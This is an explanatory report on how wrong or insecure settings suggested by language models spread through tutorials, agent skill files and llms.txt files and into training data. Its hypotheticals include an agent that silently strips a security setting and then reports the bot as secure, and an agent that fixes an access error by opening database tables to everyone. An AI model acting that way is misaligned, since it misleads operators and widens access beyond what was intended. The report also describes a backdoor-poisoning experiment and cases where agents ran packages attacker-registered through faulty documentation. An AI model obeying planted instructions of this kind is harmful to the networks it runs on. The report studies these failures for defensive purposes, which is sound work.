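Mousavi and colleagues later asked for a security review in 38 of the saved chats. Copilot corrected the protocol version in 13 of 14 cases but added the missing name check in only 42%. So a user who asks for a review may get a safer answer that still has a serious gap.

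Developers also missed security problems with a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. In *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) watched 14 professionals use it for tasks that did not mention security, and only two noticed a security problem. One saw that the model's code took the user's identity from the request, so anyone could edit another person's profile. The other asked the model whether any concerns remained.

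The researchers interviewed the participants about security just before the tasks, and most rated their trust in AI at only 4 to 7 out of 10, but they still rarely checked its work. However, one participant who was satisfied with the result said it would not have been good enough at work. The study also had no group working without AI, so it can't show that the model made anyone less careful.

### Settings chosen by non-experts

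*I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (Lit, Crowder and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment closest to everyday configuration advice. The researchers asked 15 people, none of them security professionals, to set up a Windows computer with help from a chatbot. The five tasks covered passwords, antivirus software, the firewall, disk encryption and the screen lock. For the last two tasks in each session, the researchers secretly switched to a model they had trained to give bad advice, such as using a password of three or four characters.

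Participants followed the bad advice in 16 of 30 tasks, though the paper also reports that eight people followed all of it and four followed some, which suggests a total slightly above 16. Most participants saw that turning off the screen lock was a bad idea, but they were less sure about antivirus software and firewall ports. One person followed the instructions to open the ports despite having "little confidence in their correctness".

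Some people trusted the chatbot more because it sent them to the right Windows menu, even though it then recommended a bad choice. Users could similarly trust a valid but insecure setting because they find it where the model said it would be.

These participants had no web access and were instructed to act on the chatbot's advice, so people at home may be more careful. But in an earlier pilot study, *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (2024), all the participants who received a model's advice on whether security threats were real accepted its first answer. Most of them had little security training.

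Checking a model's advice against other sources doesn't always help. Research cited in *Learned, Lagged, LLM-splained* (2024) found that the security advice available to the public was often contradictory and ambiguous.

### Advice for survivors of abuse

Some people can't safely test a setting, such as abuse victims whose partners watch them through spyware, shared accounts or location trackers. If a victim follows bad advice, the partner may keep watching in another way or notice the change and retaliate.

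In *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026), Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues at New York University and the University of Wisconsin–Madison tested how well models answer questions about such abuse. They compiled 193 questions from research papers, Reddit and Quora, and put them to GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Ruth and Aimee, two chatbots designed for survivors of partner violence.

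Two expert raters judged 268 answers to questions that did not seem to come from abusers, 139 from GPT-4o and 43 from each of the other three. They found 86% lacking in accuracy, completeness or safety. The share with at least some inaccuracy ranged from 44% for GPT-4o to 62% for Ruth, and the share rated unsafe ranged from 54% for GPT-4o to 74% for Aimee.

Many of the errors involved settings that make sense in other circumstances. On 19 occasions, the models recommended securing the home Wi-Fi against a partner who lived there or against spyware already on a device. On 80 occasions, they failed to warn that changing a setting or account could provoke the abuser.

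One important omission was enough for an answer to count toward the 86%, which is a strict standard. The two raters first checked their agreement on 30 answers and agreed well on completeness and safety. But both rated all 30 as fully accurate, so the check did not test whether they would agree on what was inaccurate. The models are also old, although the prompts helped them by telling them to put safety first.

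Prakash and colleagues then asked 114 survivors how confident they would feel following the answers and how difficult that would be. The ratings did not differ significantly between the answers that experts considered perfect and the rest, but only 22 answers were perfect, so the comparison could have missed a real difference. Some survivors saw problems, and their comments expressed doubt about the reliability of the advice 54 times and fear of escalation 72 times.

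### Open databases in AI-built applications

Lovable is a service that builds web applications from plain-language descriptions. Many of these applications keep their data in Supabase, a hosted database service. The visitor's browser sends requests to the database with a public key that anyone can find in the page's code. This is safe only if the database has rules about which rows each visitor can read or change, a feature called row-level security. For a table of user profiles, the rules might look like this:

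```
alter table profiles enable row level security;
create policy "own profile" on profiles
  for select using (auth.uid() = user_id);
```

These commands turn the feature on and let users read only their own profiles. Without such rules, a stranger with the public key may be able to download the whole table.

On March 20, 2025, Matt Palmer found this problem on Linkable, a site built with Lovable, and extracted the email addresses of about 500 users. He could also write to the site's database, and added a record marked as paid without paying. *Statement on CVE-2025-48757* (Palmer, 2025) describes a scan of 1,645 projects from Lovable's showcase, 170 of which had inadequate rules. The exposed data included names, phone numbers, payment details and API keys, secret codes that give software access to an account.

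In April 2025, Lovable added a security scan, but according to Palmer, it only checked whether an access rule existed, so a rule that let everyone read everything would have passed.

It isn't clear who or what was responsible for the missing rules. Palmer's technical note, *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), attributes them to insufficient default rules in the projects Lovable generated. In the first email to Lovable, Palmer more tentatively suggested that many users did not understand row-level security, and that Lovable's software made insecure requests when users connected a database without configuring it properly. Palmer worked at Replit, a competitor of Lovable.

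*CVE-2025-48757 Detail*, the US National Vulnerability Database entry, marks the flaw as disputed because Lovable holds that customers are responsible for protecting their applications' data. That dispute over responsibility doesn't settle what the model wrote. Palmer's statement doesn't include the prompts or the generated database rules for the 170 projects, so the model's role is an inference.

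Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had the same gap in January 2026. *Hacking Moltbook*, a report by the cloud security company Wiz, describes how its researchers found the public key in the page's code and no row-level security. They could edit posts and read 1.5 million login tokens for agents, 35,000 email addresses, and private messages, some of which contained keys for OpenAI accounts. Moltbook closed the gaps about three hours after Wiz first contacted it.

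The evidence that a model was involved is more direct here, because Moltbook's founder said publicly, "I didn't write a single line of code". But this doesn't show that the model caused the missing rule. The founder could have created the tables in Supabase's control panel without writing code, or the model could have suggested a rule that nobody applied. Wiz traced the problem to a single Supabase setting but did not publish the prompt or the model's output.

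Neither Palmer nor Wiz documents a theft by criminals or a loss to a user. However, Palmer cites a Palantir engineer who independently extracted home addresses and personal debts from Lovable-built sites and posted about it.

Two larger scans followed in 2026. The security company UpGuard checked websites that use Supabase, according to *Security monitoring for AI-built apps*, a page by Abbi Labs, which sells such checks. KIberblick's *Lovable-Apps* (2026) reports a scan by Crissy Field, a security company in Hamburg, with the newspaper Handelsblatt.

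| Scan | Sites checked | Sites found open |
|---|---|---|
| Palmer, March 2025 | 1,645 Lovable showcase projects | 170 (10%) |
| UpGuard, September 2026 | About 300,000 websites using Supabase | 16,326 (5%) |
| Crissy Field, November 2026 | 34,545 Lovable projects using Supabase | 24,664 (71%) |

The 71% counts every project that sent database entries to a visitor who had not logged in, even if those entries were meant to be public, like a shop's product list. The 7,403 projects that returned entries containing email addresses, 21% of those checked, are a better indication of mistakes, though some may have been public contact addresses. UpGuard asked each site for a table named "users", so it would have missed sensitive tables with other names. The methods differ too much to show whether Lovable has improved or whether AI-built sites are worse than others.

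News coverage can make a model's role look more certain than it is. Antipov (2026) reports more than 16,000 cases under the headline *ИИ собрал приложение, но забыл закрыть базу* ("AI built the app but forgot to lock the database"). But Abbi Labs describes UpGuard's sample as websites that use Supabase, which can include sites people programmed themselves.

### Why the author of a setting is usually unknown

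Vulnerability records describe a flaw so that others can recognise and fix it, which seldom requires knowing who wrote the setting. The entry for the Lovable flaw at GCVE (2025), another vulnerability database, lists the product, the affected versions, the type of weakness and whether a demonstration attack exists, but not who or what chose the database rules. Even AVID (2026), a database of AI vulnerabilities, lists Moltbook as the developer and missing rules as the cause without identifying who or what left them out.

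Evidence linking a breach to a chatbot's advice is also often missing. If the chatbot left out a rule, the configuration contains no line to trace back to it. A project's history may show who saved a change, but not that the person copied it from a chatbot. After a breach, a company has little reason to publish an employee's chats.

To show that a setting recommended by a model caused an exposure, an investigator would need the prompt, the answer, and proof that someone applied the answer and that the exposure resulted from it. Lit and colleagues had most of this evidence in the laboratory because they recorded the chats and the changes to Windows. The public reports on Lovable and Moltbook lack most of it.

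Estimates of harm can be too low or too high. If an administrator pastes in a bad firewall rule from a chatbot, investigators will probably attribute the breach to human error and not count the model's part. But a count of every exposure in AI-built applications also includes mistakes by their owners, and it doesn't show how many of those owners would have left the database open without AI. Estimating that would require comparing the rate of open databases with the rate in similar applications that people programmed themselves, and nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

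Changing a default can reduce the harm, whoever is at fault. According to Abbi Labs, Supabase stopped opening new tables to these requests by default on October 30, 2026, though existing tables keep their current access. A model trained on the old default may now build an application that can't read its own tables, and an agent could then fix the error by giving everyone access to them.

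## How do wrong settings spread through tutorials and repositories?

Wrong settings spread when someone saves or publishes them and other people copy them without testing them. In the best-documented case that began with a language model, the model invented a package name, and recommendations for the nonexistent package ended up in 237 code repositories. No one seems to have traced an invented configuration key in the same way, but one could spread the same way because people often copy whole files without checking every line.

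Suppose a model suggests the invented key `minspecial` to someone writing a guide to Linux password rules, who pastes it into the guide. A reader copies the example into a repository, a shared folder that keeps the history of a project's files. Other people copy the repository, and one of them translates its instructions. Eventually an agent reads the instructions and edits a real server. Nobody along the way gets an error, because the password module ignores unknown keys. People who find the later copies are also less likely to know which software version the advice was for or whether the model expressed doubt.

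### Copying before language models

Programmers were copying insecure code from the web before chatbots existed. *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful* (2017) looked for 1,161 insecure snippets from Stack Overflow in 1,305,820 Android apps. It found security-related code from the site in 15.4% of the apps, and 97.9% of those, or about 197,000 apps, contained at least one insecure snippet.

Android advice on the site included code that did not properly check server certificates and code that misused Android's encryption functions. Such code often works, so programmers have no obvious reason to look at it again.

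*A UK Case Study on Cybersecurity Education and Accreditation* (2019) notes that the count could be too low or too high. It could be too low because the researchers labelled a snippet insecure only if they could demonstrate the problem, so an outdated encryption protocol did not automatically count. It could be too high because some apps may have used an insecure snippet in a way that did no harm.

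Other programmers can add a warning below a public answer on Stack Overflow. A chatbot gives its answer to one person, so nobody else can correct it until that person publishes it, and by then it may look like the person's own work.

Boing Boing (2025) describes an early case in which models recommended an invented package name for a tool from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A researcher named Lanyado uploaded an empty package under that name, and it received more than 30,000 downloads in three months. The name also appeared in the README, or introductory file, of a research project at Alibaba, though a person could have made the same mistake without copying a chatbot.

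### From one commit to 237 repositories

A *skill file* is a text file of instructions that an agent loads to learn a task. On October 17, 2025, a single commit, or saved set of changes, added 47 skill files to a GitHub repository called wshobson/agents. According to Eriksen, in *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, a language model wrote them and no human appears to have reviewed them. At least two of the files contained commands like this one:

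```
npx react-codeshift --transform=react-codeshift/transforms/new-jsx-transform.js ./src
```

The command `npx` runs a package from npm, the JavaScript registry, and can download it first. This line tells `npx` to run react-codeshift, but npm had no package with that name. Eriksen thinks the model combined the names of two real tools for rewriting code automatically, jscodeshift and react-codemod. The line looks like a way to update old code written with React, a library for building web pages. Its file path is also convincing because it has the same structure as the paths in real commands.

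The invented name spread mainly because people copied the whole repository. About 100 forks (complete copies made on GitHub) kept the skill file in its original place. One user copied the file into more than 30 of their own repositories, and others moved it to different folders. Someone also translated it into Japanese. In one copy, someone replaced `npx` with `bunx`, a similar command, but left the invented name on the same line unchanged.

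By January 2026, the package name was in 237 repositories, and Eriksen traced them all to the same commit. Forking a repository copies every file in it, and the person who forks it may never open most of them, so these were not 237 separate decisions to recommend the package. None of the copies was in a major project, and Eriksen calls the spread "viral, but shallow".

On January 14, 2026, Eriksen registered the name on npm and published a harmless package under it. It had about 74 downloads that day, then 4, 1, 3, 1 and 3 over the next five days. A new npm package usually gets 60 to 100 downloads on its first day from security scanners and from services that copy the registry. Eriksen says downloads of similar unclaimed names then drop to zero, and he concludes that the 12 later downloads came from agents following the skill files.

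This account is a security vendor's report of its own experiment. Eriksen works for Aikido, which sells protection against malicious packages. The download figures don't identify who made each request, so they can't distinguish an agent from a person following the same instructions. It is also an inference, though a reasonable one, that a model invented the name, based on the name's form and the file it appeared in. Nobody was harmed, but an attacker could have registered the name first.

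The number of copies of a command is a poor guide to how many people run it. Eriksen's *npx Confusion* describes registering 128 package names that appeared in `npx` commands but that nobody had published. Between July 2025 and January 2026, these packages received 121,539 downloads in total. The name `styleguidist` appeared in 246 npm packages and had 805 downloads, while `cucumber-js` appeared in 28 and had 32,110.

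Three names accounted for 79% of those downloads, and all three refer to real tools that npm lists under other names. For example, people typed `depcruise` when the package is called `dependency-cruiser`. These look like ordinary documentation mistakes that could happen without a language model. They caused far more downloads than react-codeshift did, at an average of about 3,900 a week across the 128 names.

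A skill file can contain a configuration key as easily as a command, but the spread of a key would be harder to measure. Eriksen registered a package name and could then count its downloads. A configuration key has no download counter, so a researcher would have to search public files for it and would miss every private copy.

### Instructions for agents on company websites

Some websites publish a file called llms.txt, a short guide to the site for language models. On a software company's site, it often includes installation instructions. In August 2026, news outlets reported that researchers had scanned the sites of defence contractors, technology companies and Fortune 500 members. The scan covered 6,214 domains and 8,265 files, according to Schneier (2026) in *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks*. Of those files, 120 pointed to packages or domain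 names that nobody had registered. Each was on a different site, so the problem affected about 2% of the domains.

*Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code*, from Tom's Hardware, attributes the research to a company called Pandex. It gives a total of 8,565 files, which differs from Schneier's figure by one digit, so one of them may be a typo. It also reports 237 faulty references, which are unrelated to Eriksen's 237 repositories. The 237 references can be consistent with a count of 120 files, because one file can contain several.

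Pandex registered a handful of the names and published packages that contacted its server when run. The first response arrived after four minutes, according to Tom's Hardware. One from a Fortune 500 company came within an hour, followed by a few dozen more from other large companies and startups.

The packages also recorded which programs had started each installation, including Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Nous Research's agent Hermes. These records are much better evidence that agents act on written instructions than the react-codeshift downloads, which could have come from anyone. Schneier quotes Alon Hertz, one of the researchers: "Agents treat vendor docs as ground truth and don't question them". Pandex also found one case in which someone had already used the trick to distribute real malware.

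Many of the faulty references may have nothing to do with language models. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* lists invented documentation as only one of several possible causes. The causes in the two news articles fall into three groups:

| What happened | Type of error |
|---|---|
| Developers renamed, moved or abandoned the package | Outdated |
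| The company let its domain name expire | Outdated |
| The writer mistyped the name | Invented, by a person or a model |
| A model made up the name | Invented |
| The documentation named a package before its release | Too early |

None of the three reports gives a number for each cause, so the 120 sites can't all be counted as cases of model invention. An attacker can exploit any of these errors in the same way, but the repair differs because an outdated reference may have a current replacement, while an invented one may never have referred to a real package.

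Language models write some llms.txt files. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026) examined 584,107 of them. Templates, mostly from website builders and plugins, produced 68%. Only 1.43%, or about 8,350 files, had obvious traces of a chatbot, such as the unfilled placeholder "[Insert company name]". The true share is probably higher, because chatbot text doesn't always leave such traces. Common Crawl sampled websites of every kind, so its figures can't show who wrote the files that Pandex found.

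The same analysis includes an incorrect entry from ProForm's llms.txt, which listed Common Crawl's crawler, a program that collects web pages, as blocked in June 2026. Crawlers obey a different file, robots.txt, and when Common Crawl checked the site's copy in August, it did not mention that crawler and allowed all crawlers. An agent that relied on llms.txt would have reported a restriction that did not exist.

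*We Analyzed 137K Sites* (Linehan, 2026) found that 97% of the llms.txt files in its sample received no requests in May 2026, so a mistake in a typical file may never reach an agent. Software documentation is probably an exception, given that Pandex received dozens of responses after registering only a few names.

### Guides that disagree with the manual

Guides can also spread false claims about how a program handles a bad setting. OpenClaw, which connects agents to chat services, changes quickly and has many unofficial guides. Kaxo's *openclaw doctor --fix*, which covers versions from early 2026, says the gateway ignores invalid keys and starts without an error. OpenClaw's own manual, as of November 2026, says an unknown key prevents the gateway from starting. CoClaw's *Gateway won't start*, an unofficial guide updated in June 2026, agrees with the manual.

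A reader who believes Kaxo may leave a doubtful key in their file, thinking it harmless, and the gateway may then fail at the next restart. If Kaxo is right about an older version, a user of that version who follows the current manual may wrongly take a successful start as proof that every key is real.

Kaxo may have described its own version correctly, or it may have drawn too broad a conclusion from a gateway that was already running. In its example, a `thinkingDefault` key in the wrong part of the file stopped later changes from taking effect, with no error message. That resembles the manual's account of a running gateway, which skips an invalid edit and keeps its previous settings. Testing the old version could settle the question.

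The guides' sample files also differ from the manual. Kaxo lists agents under `agents.list`, where the manual uses `agents.entries`. CoClaw warns readers about keys from old documentation and plausible community snippets, but its minimal example uses the key `agent` where the manual uses `agents.defaults`. A command further down the page uses the manual's form. These differences could be leftovers from earlier versions. Nobody has shown whether people or models wrote these guides, and either could produce the same outdated examples.

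A guide can also spread a setting that is valid but insecure. The quick-reference table in Kaxo's guide recommends setting `sandbox.mode` to "off" when scheduled jobs can't reach the network. The sandbox limits an agent's access to the rest of the machine and the network. Much further down, the guide suggests a list of permitted network addresses for anyone who finds "off" too permissive. A reader who stops at the table will not see this safer option.

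Other common advice can hide a configuration error instead of fixing it. Both guides recommend the repair command `openclaw doctor --fix` when the configuration is invalid. According to Kaxo, the command removes keys that OpenClaw doesn't recognise and saves a backup, but doesn't list what it removed. Suppose an agent adds an invented key to keep strangers from messaging the bot. The gateway refuses to start, the agent runs the repair command, and the gateway starts again without the key. The agent may then report that the bot is secure, although nothing restricts who can message it. According to the manual, running `openclaw doctor` without `--fix` shows the problems first.

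### What slows the spread

When a mistake causes an obvious error, people who test it don't pass it on. Eriksen's project began when the official documentation for MikroORM, a database library, recommended the command `npx mikro-orm-esm`. Running it produced a "404 Not Found" error from npm because the package did not exist.

That protection disappears as soon as someone registers the name. `npx` then only prompts the user to confirm the installation, and the prompt doesn't show the publisher's name. Eriksen recommends the option `--no-install`, which makes `npx` fail unless the package is already on the machine. npm rejects some new names that are too similar to existing ones, but it accepted react-codeshift.

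People who copy a file without running it don't see the errors it would produce. Before January 14, anyone who tried the react-codeshift command should have got an error, but the name reached 237 repositories in three months.

Strict validation of settings can serve the same purpose as npm's error. In CoClaw's example, OpenClaw's developers renamed a key ending in `ttlHours` to end in `idleHours`. After an upgrade, OpenClaw may report that it has converted the old key but still refuse to start until the file itself is changed. This frustrates users but makes the old key hard to overlook. CoClaw advises trusting the installed program's own checks when they conflict with an example from a guide or forum.

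Corrections spread less easily than mistakes. If the owner of a repository fixes a skill file, existing forks keep the old text until their owners update them, and translations and pasted copies have no link to the original. Eriksen advises people to search their own repositories for `react-codeshift`, replace it with one of the real tools, and review skill files as carefully as code. GitHub's history made it possible to trace all the copies to one commit, but a paragraph pasted from a chatbot into a blog has no such history.

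Maintainers can also make a wrong name safe by adopting it. Eriksen suggests that developers of command-line tools register obvious aliases and misspellings before an attacker does. Developers could similarly accept an invented setting name as another name for the real setting, much as OpenSSH accepts some old keywords. There seems to be no documented case of developers doing this for a security setting that models invented.

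Adding support for a wrong setting would not always be simple. To support `minspecial = 2`, the password library would have to convert it to `ocredit = -2`. The new key would also work only from the release that added it, so the same line would still do nothing on servers running older releases.

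## Do the errors get into later training data?

Published errors get into later training data, and at least one nonsense phrase has turned up in the output of several generations of models. But no published study seems to have traced an invented setting from one model's answer into a later model. For a setting to spread this way, someone has to publish it, a web crawler has to collect the page, the page has to get through the developer's filters, and the new model has to learn the setting well enough to repeat it. There is evidence for each step, but it comes from different kinds of error.

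### How much of the web is machine-written?

The largest recent study, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026), estimates that about 24% of web pages contained AI-written or AI-edited text in August 2026. That share had grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year over the previous two years. The study analysed 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive that regularly saves a large part of the public web.

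Programs that detect AI text miss some of it and wrongly flag some human writing. The study's main detector, an open version of Pangram, missed about 27% of fully AI-written English text in tests, and 64% of AI text in other languages. The study measured false alarms by running the detector on pages saved before 2022, when language models had written very little of the web. The detector flagged 4.5% of the English pages and 28.5% of those that mixed English with another language.

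With a single detector, the correction for these mistakes is

true share = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

If the detector flags 40% of mixed-language pages, with a false alarm rate of 28.5% and a detection rate of 72.5%, the true share is (0.40 − 0.285)/(0.725 − 0.285), or about 26%. Visokay and colleagues used a version of this calculation that combines two detectors and allows error rates to vary by kind of page.

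Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* used the same open detector on 490,000 English pages and reported the share it flagged, without this correction. That share was about 10% for July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Pew says 10% of the web now shows signs of AI authorship* (2026). This is hard to reconcile with Visokay and colleagues' estimate of 33% for English-only pages. If the detector also missed 27% of the AI text in Pew's sample, correcting for that would only raise 10% to about 14%. The studies chose their detection thresholds in different ways, and Visokay and colleagues left out pages with little text, but nobody seems to have worked out how much each choice affects the estimates.

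Estimates for new pages agree more closely. Pew Research Center found signs of AI in 35% of pages with a stated publication date after ChatGPT's release. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) also estimated roughly 35% for English-language websites newly published by mid-2025, in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*. They used samples from the Internet Archive and a commercial version of Pangram.

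None of these figures measures how much configuration advice is machine-written, or how much of that is wrong. Dolezal and colleagues found no significant relationship between the amount of AI text in a given month and how common false statements were. Their sample covered websites in general, so they could easily have missed a change in something as specialised as password rules.

When models write from each other's articles, they can also repeat false claims without endorsing them. Liu (2026), in *When Generated Information Returns*, had four models write articles about 12 facts over five rounds, without retraining them. The source material always contained more false accounts than true ones. When the models' own articles replaced some of the outside sources, the share of final articles containing the complete false claim rose by 7.29 points, while the share endorsing it fell by 8.33 points.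 Similarly, an article might report that "some guides recommend `minspecial`" without recommending it, and a crawler would still collect the invented key.

### From a web page to a training set

Common Crawl is the best-documented route for web text into training data. It supplied over 80% of the tokens (short pieces of text) in GPT-3's training data, according to Mozilla Foundation's *How Common Crawl Data Infrastructure Shaped the Battle Royale over Generative AI*. Developers usually filter such text and remove duplicates before training.

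Removing duplicates should reduce the number of copies of an error, but *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) notes that near-duplicates and paraphrased pages remain in training data. If a hundred people fork a repository with a faulty skill file, deduplication may leave only one copy of the file. A translation or a rewritten tutorial is more likely to survive as a separate document.

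Filters don't reliably remove wrong technical values either. The organisation that publishes Internet standards, the documents that define how networked software communicates, keeps a list of verified corrections to them. In *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, Gracia (2026) searched a sample of FineWeb, a public training dataset, for 2,321 of the corrected mistakes and found at least 60. One gives the number of an option in DHCP, the system that assigns network addresses to devices, as 51 instead of 53. The sample contained the corrected text for only two of the 60.

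The option number is much like a setting, so this is good evidence that a wrong value can reach a training set. The rate is less certain, partly because an AI model did almost all the reading and classifying. The count also depends on which date is used. Gracia counted only pages that the crawler saved more than a month after someone reported the mistake. Only two cases remained under a stricter rule based on when the correction was last updated, mostly because many corrections had received a new date in 2019.

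A model trained on a dataset that contains errors doesn't necessarily repeat them. Gracia asked five models 59 questions about corrected mistakes in European Union law. When a model committed to one version, it gave the uncorrected one 45% of the time. But when Gracia compared a model trained on a legal dataset full of these mistakes with the model it was built from, the legal model did not prefer the wrong versions more often. The wrong answers may therefore have come from a source other than that dataset.

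Models also had trouble identifying the current version. When Gracia showed them both passages side by side, they chose the corrected one 53% of the time, little better than chance. This rose to 93% when labels gave the date of each passage and identified the correction, but settings copied into tutorials seldom have such labels.

### Why this differs from model collapse

People often discuss machine-written training data in terms of *model collapse*. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained successive generations of language models on text written by earlier ones. The output became worse, and the models lost rare material first.

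A simple calculation shows why rare material disappears. Suppose that one document in a collection of 1,000 mentions the real key `ocredit`. A model learns from the collection and writes 1,000 new documents, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of mentioning the key. The chance that none of them does is

(1 − 1/1000)^1000 ≈ 37%

If the next model is trained only on the new documents, and none of them mentions `ocredit`, it has no record of the key. If the key does survive, it can still be lost in the same way in any later generation.

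Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) replied that collapse depends on throwing the old text away. When they kept the original human text and added the synthetic text to it, their models did not collapse. In the example, the original document about `ocredit` would stay in the collection whatever later models wrote. Dolezal and colleagues point out that it is also unclear whether collapse occurs only when models train on text from the same kind of model or also when the text comes from many different models.

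Keeping the human text in the training data protects real settings, but it doesn't remove invented ones. A collection with every real manual can still include twenty tutorials that recommend the invented setting `minspecial`. A model trained on it could do well on general tests and still give the wrong setting name for a password configuration file. Model collapse should be easier to notice than this kind of error, because it makes a model worse at many things at once.

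The overall share of machine-written text is therefore a poor measure of this problem. For a particular setting, the number of documents with the wrong name relative to the number with the right one probably matters more. A few bad pages about OpenSSH would be outnumbered by decades of correct examples, but a few about an obscure tool might be most of the training data on it.

### How few documents are enough?

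*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a few hundred documents can change a model's behaviour, however large the rest of its training data. In the experiment, researchers mostly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute deliberately planted a *backdoor*, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger.

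Each planted document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 of these documents into the training data and trained 72 models, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, from scratch. They also trained the larger models on more clean text.

With 250 planted documents, models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise, but with 100 the attack did not work. The effect of the 250 documents was similar across sizes, even though they made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest models and only 0.00016% for the largest. A few hundred bad pages could therefore be harmful even in an enormous training set.

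The figure of 250 documents can't be applied directly to invented settings. The planted documents all paired the same trigger with the same unusual response, and presumably nothing in the clean text contradicted them. Accidental errors are less consistent, and correct advice often contradicts them. An invented setting for a rarely discussed tool is less likely to be contradicted, which makes it more like the experiment. But learning a false name is a different task from learning to produce gibberish, and it might take more than 250 documents or far fewer.

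Some evidence suggests that a model can learn from a handful of examples. In tests by Jain and colleagues, GPT-4o wrote some valid calls even to cloud functions that appeared ten times or fewer in their code collection. The model may have seen other examples elsewhere or guessed some names from a pattern, so this doesn't establish a minimum number either.

The 237 repositories that contained react-codeshift are not comparable with the 250 documents, because a filter for duplicates might reduce them to a few.

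Later training might also weaken an error. In a separate test, Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, and the backdoor slowly faded as they continued training the model on clean text. They did not test whether their backdoors would survive the further training that turns a raw model into a chatbot. Kalai and colleagues note that this stage reduces some errors learned from bad text, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Developers are less likely to have examples that correct a false option for a little-used program.

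### A nonsense phrase in several generations of models

The best-traced published error that models learned and repeated is the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy", which has no scientific meaning. *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025) traced it to two papers from the 1950s. Scanning software had joined "vegetative" in one column to "electron" in the next. The phrase then appeared in Iranian papers from 2017 and 2019, probably through a translation error, because the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by one dot.

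Snoswell and colleagues gave models passages from the original papers to complete. The earlier models GPT-2 and BERT did not produce the phrase, but GPT-3 did so consistently. The error persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The researchers compared what is known about the models' training data and identified Common Crawl as the most likely source.

According to Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds*, nearly two dozen papers contained the phrase, and the publisher Elsevier at first defended the wording. Elsevier later issued a correction.

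This case covers more steps than any other example, from collection and filtering to learning and repetition. But it doesn't show a complete loop, because the phrase began with people and scanning software, not with a language model. The later models may have learned it from the same old pages as GPT-3. The test also used passages that led towards the phrase, so it doesn't show how often a model would use it without that lead-in.

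Models also appear to pick up names from other models' text, though the names are harmless. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four current models and found that 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words, including "Elias", "Mara" and "clockmaker". These words are uncommon in published literature and in the web text used for early training, but they do occur in preference data, which developers use later to teach a model which answers people like.

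According to Gizmodo, one possible source of the names is WildChat, a collection of conversations with a chatbot based on GPT-3.5. If so, names that an old model favoured have passed into several new models without first spreading across the web. An invented configuration setting in a popular set of chat logs could spread the same way, and filtering web pages would not stop it.

### Removing what a model has learned

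Once a model has learned a wrong name, developers can try to make it forget through *machine unlearning*. In *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) compared eight unlearning methods on deprecated functions from eight Python libraries. They used three small coding models with 1.3 to 3 billion parameters and included only cases in which the model had written the deprecated function.

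The method with the best balance was Gradient Difference. Training normally lowers a model's *loss*, a number that is high when the model finds the training text unlikely. Gradient Difference adjusts the model to minimise

loss on text to keep − loss on text to forget

This makes the deprecated function less likely while reinforcing other code the model used to write. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-Coder on code it had not seen during unlearning. The last column shows its score on HumanEval, a test of short programming tasks.

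| Method | Deprecated function | Current replacement | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.9% | 20.0% | 51.8% |
| Gradient Difference | 5.1% | 35.8% | 51.2% |
| Negative Preference Optimization | 12.9% | 28.1% | 53.1% |
| Random Label Fine-tuning | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| AdaLoRA-L | 0.7% | 86.2% | 4.3% |

Random Label Fine-tuning, which trains the model to answer with unrelated text, removed the deprecated functions but also destroyed most of the model's ability to program. AdaLoRA-L, a model-editing method included for comparison, trains the model to write one chosen replacement. It was by far the best at producing that replacement, but it damaged the model's other abilities nearly as much as Random Label Fine-tuning did.

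Gradient Difference also changed the models' output on unrelated code. Qwen2.5-Coder used the same function as before in 95% of cases, but DeepSeek-Coder did so in only 76%. Liu and colleagues also found that functions deprecated after a model's training cutoff were much harder to remove. This is a serious limitation, because those are the functions a model is most likely to treat as current.

A more basic obstacle with invented settings is that nobody has a list of them, whereas Liu and colleagues started from a list of 145 deprecated functions and their replacements. Deleting every training page that contains a known false name would also delete the articles that explain the mistake, a problem Snoswell and colleagues point out with keyword filtering for their phrase.

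### How to test the whole loop

A researcher could ask an older model thousands of configuration questions and record the keys it invents. They would then check each key against every release of the tool, and against web pages from before the model came out, to make sure that the model was the first to use it. Later Common Crawl snapshots would show which of these keys people had published.

It would not be enough to find that a newer model gives the same invented key. Models often invent the same names independently, as Churilov's 104 shared package names suggest. The test therefore needs a comparison group of keys that the older model invented equally often but that never appeared online. The effect of publication would be

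(change in the rate for published keys) − (change in the rate for unpublished keys)

Suppose the older model gives keys from each group in 10% of its answers. A newer model, tested without web access, gives the published keys in 16% and the unpublished ones in 6%. The effect of publication is the difference between the two changes, 6 − (−4) = 10 percentage points. The published keys alone would show a rise of only 6 points, because the newer model is better overall.

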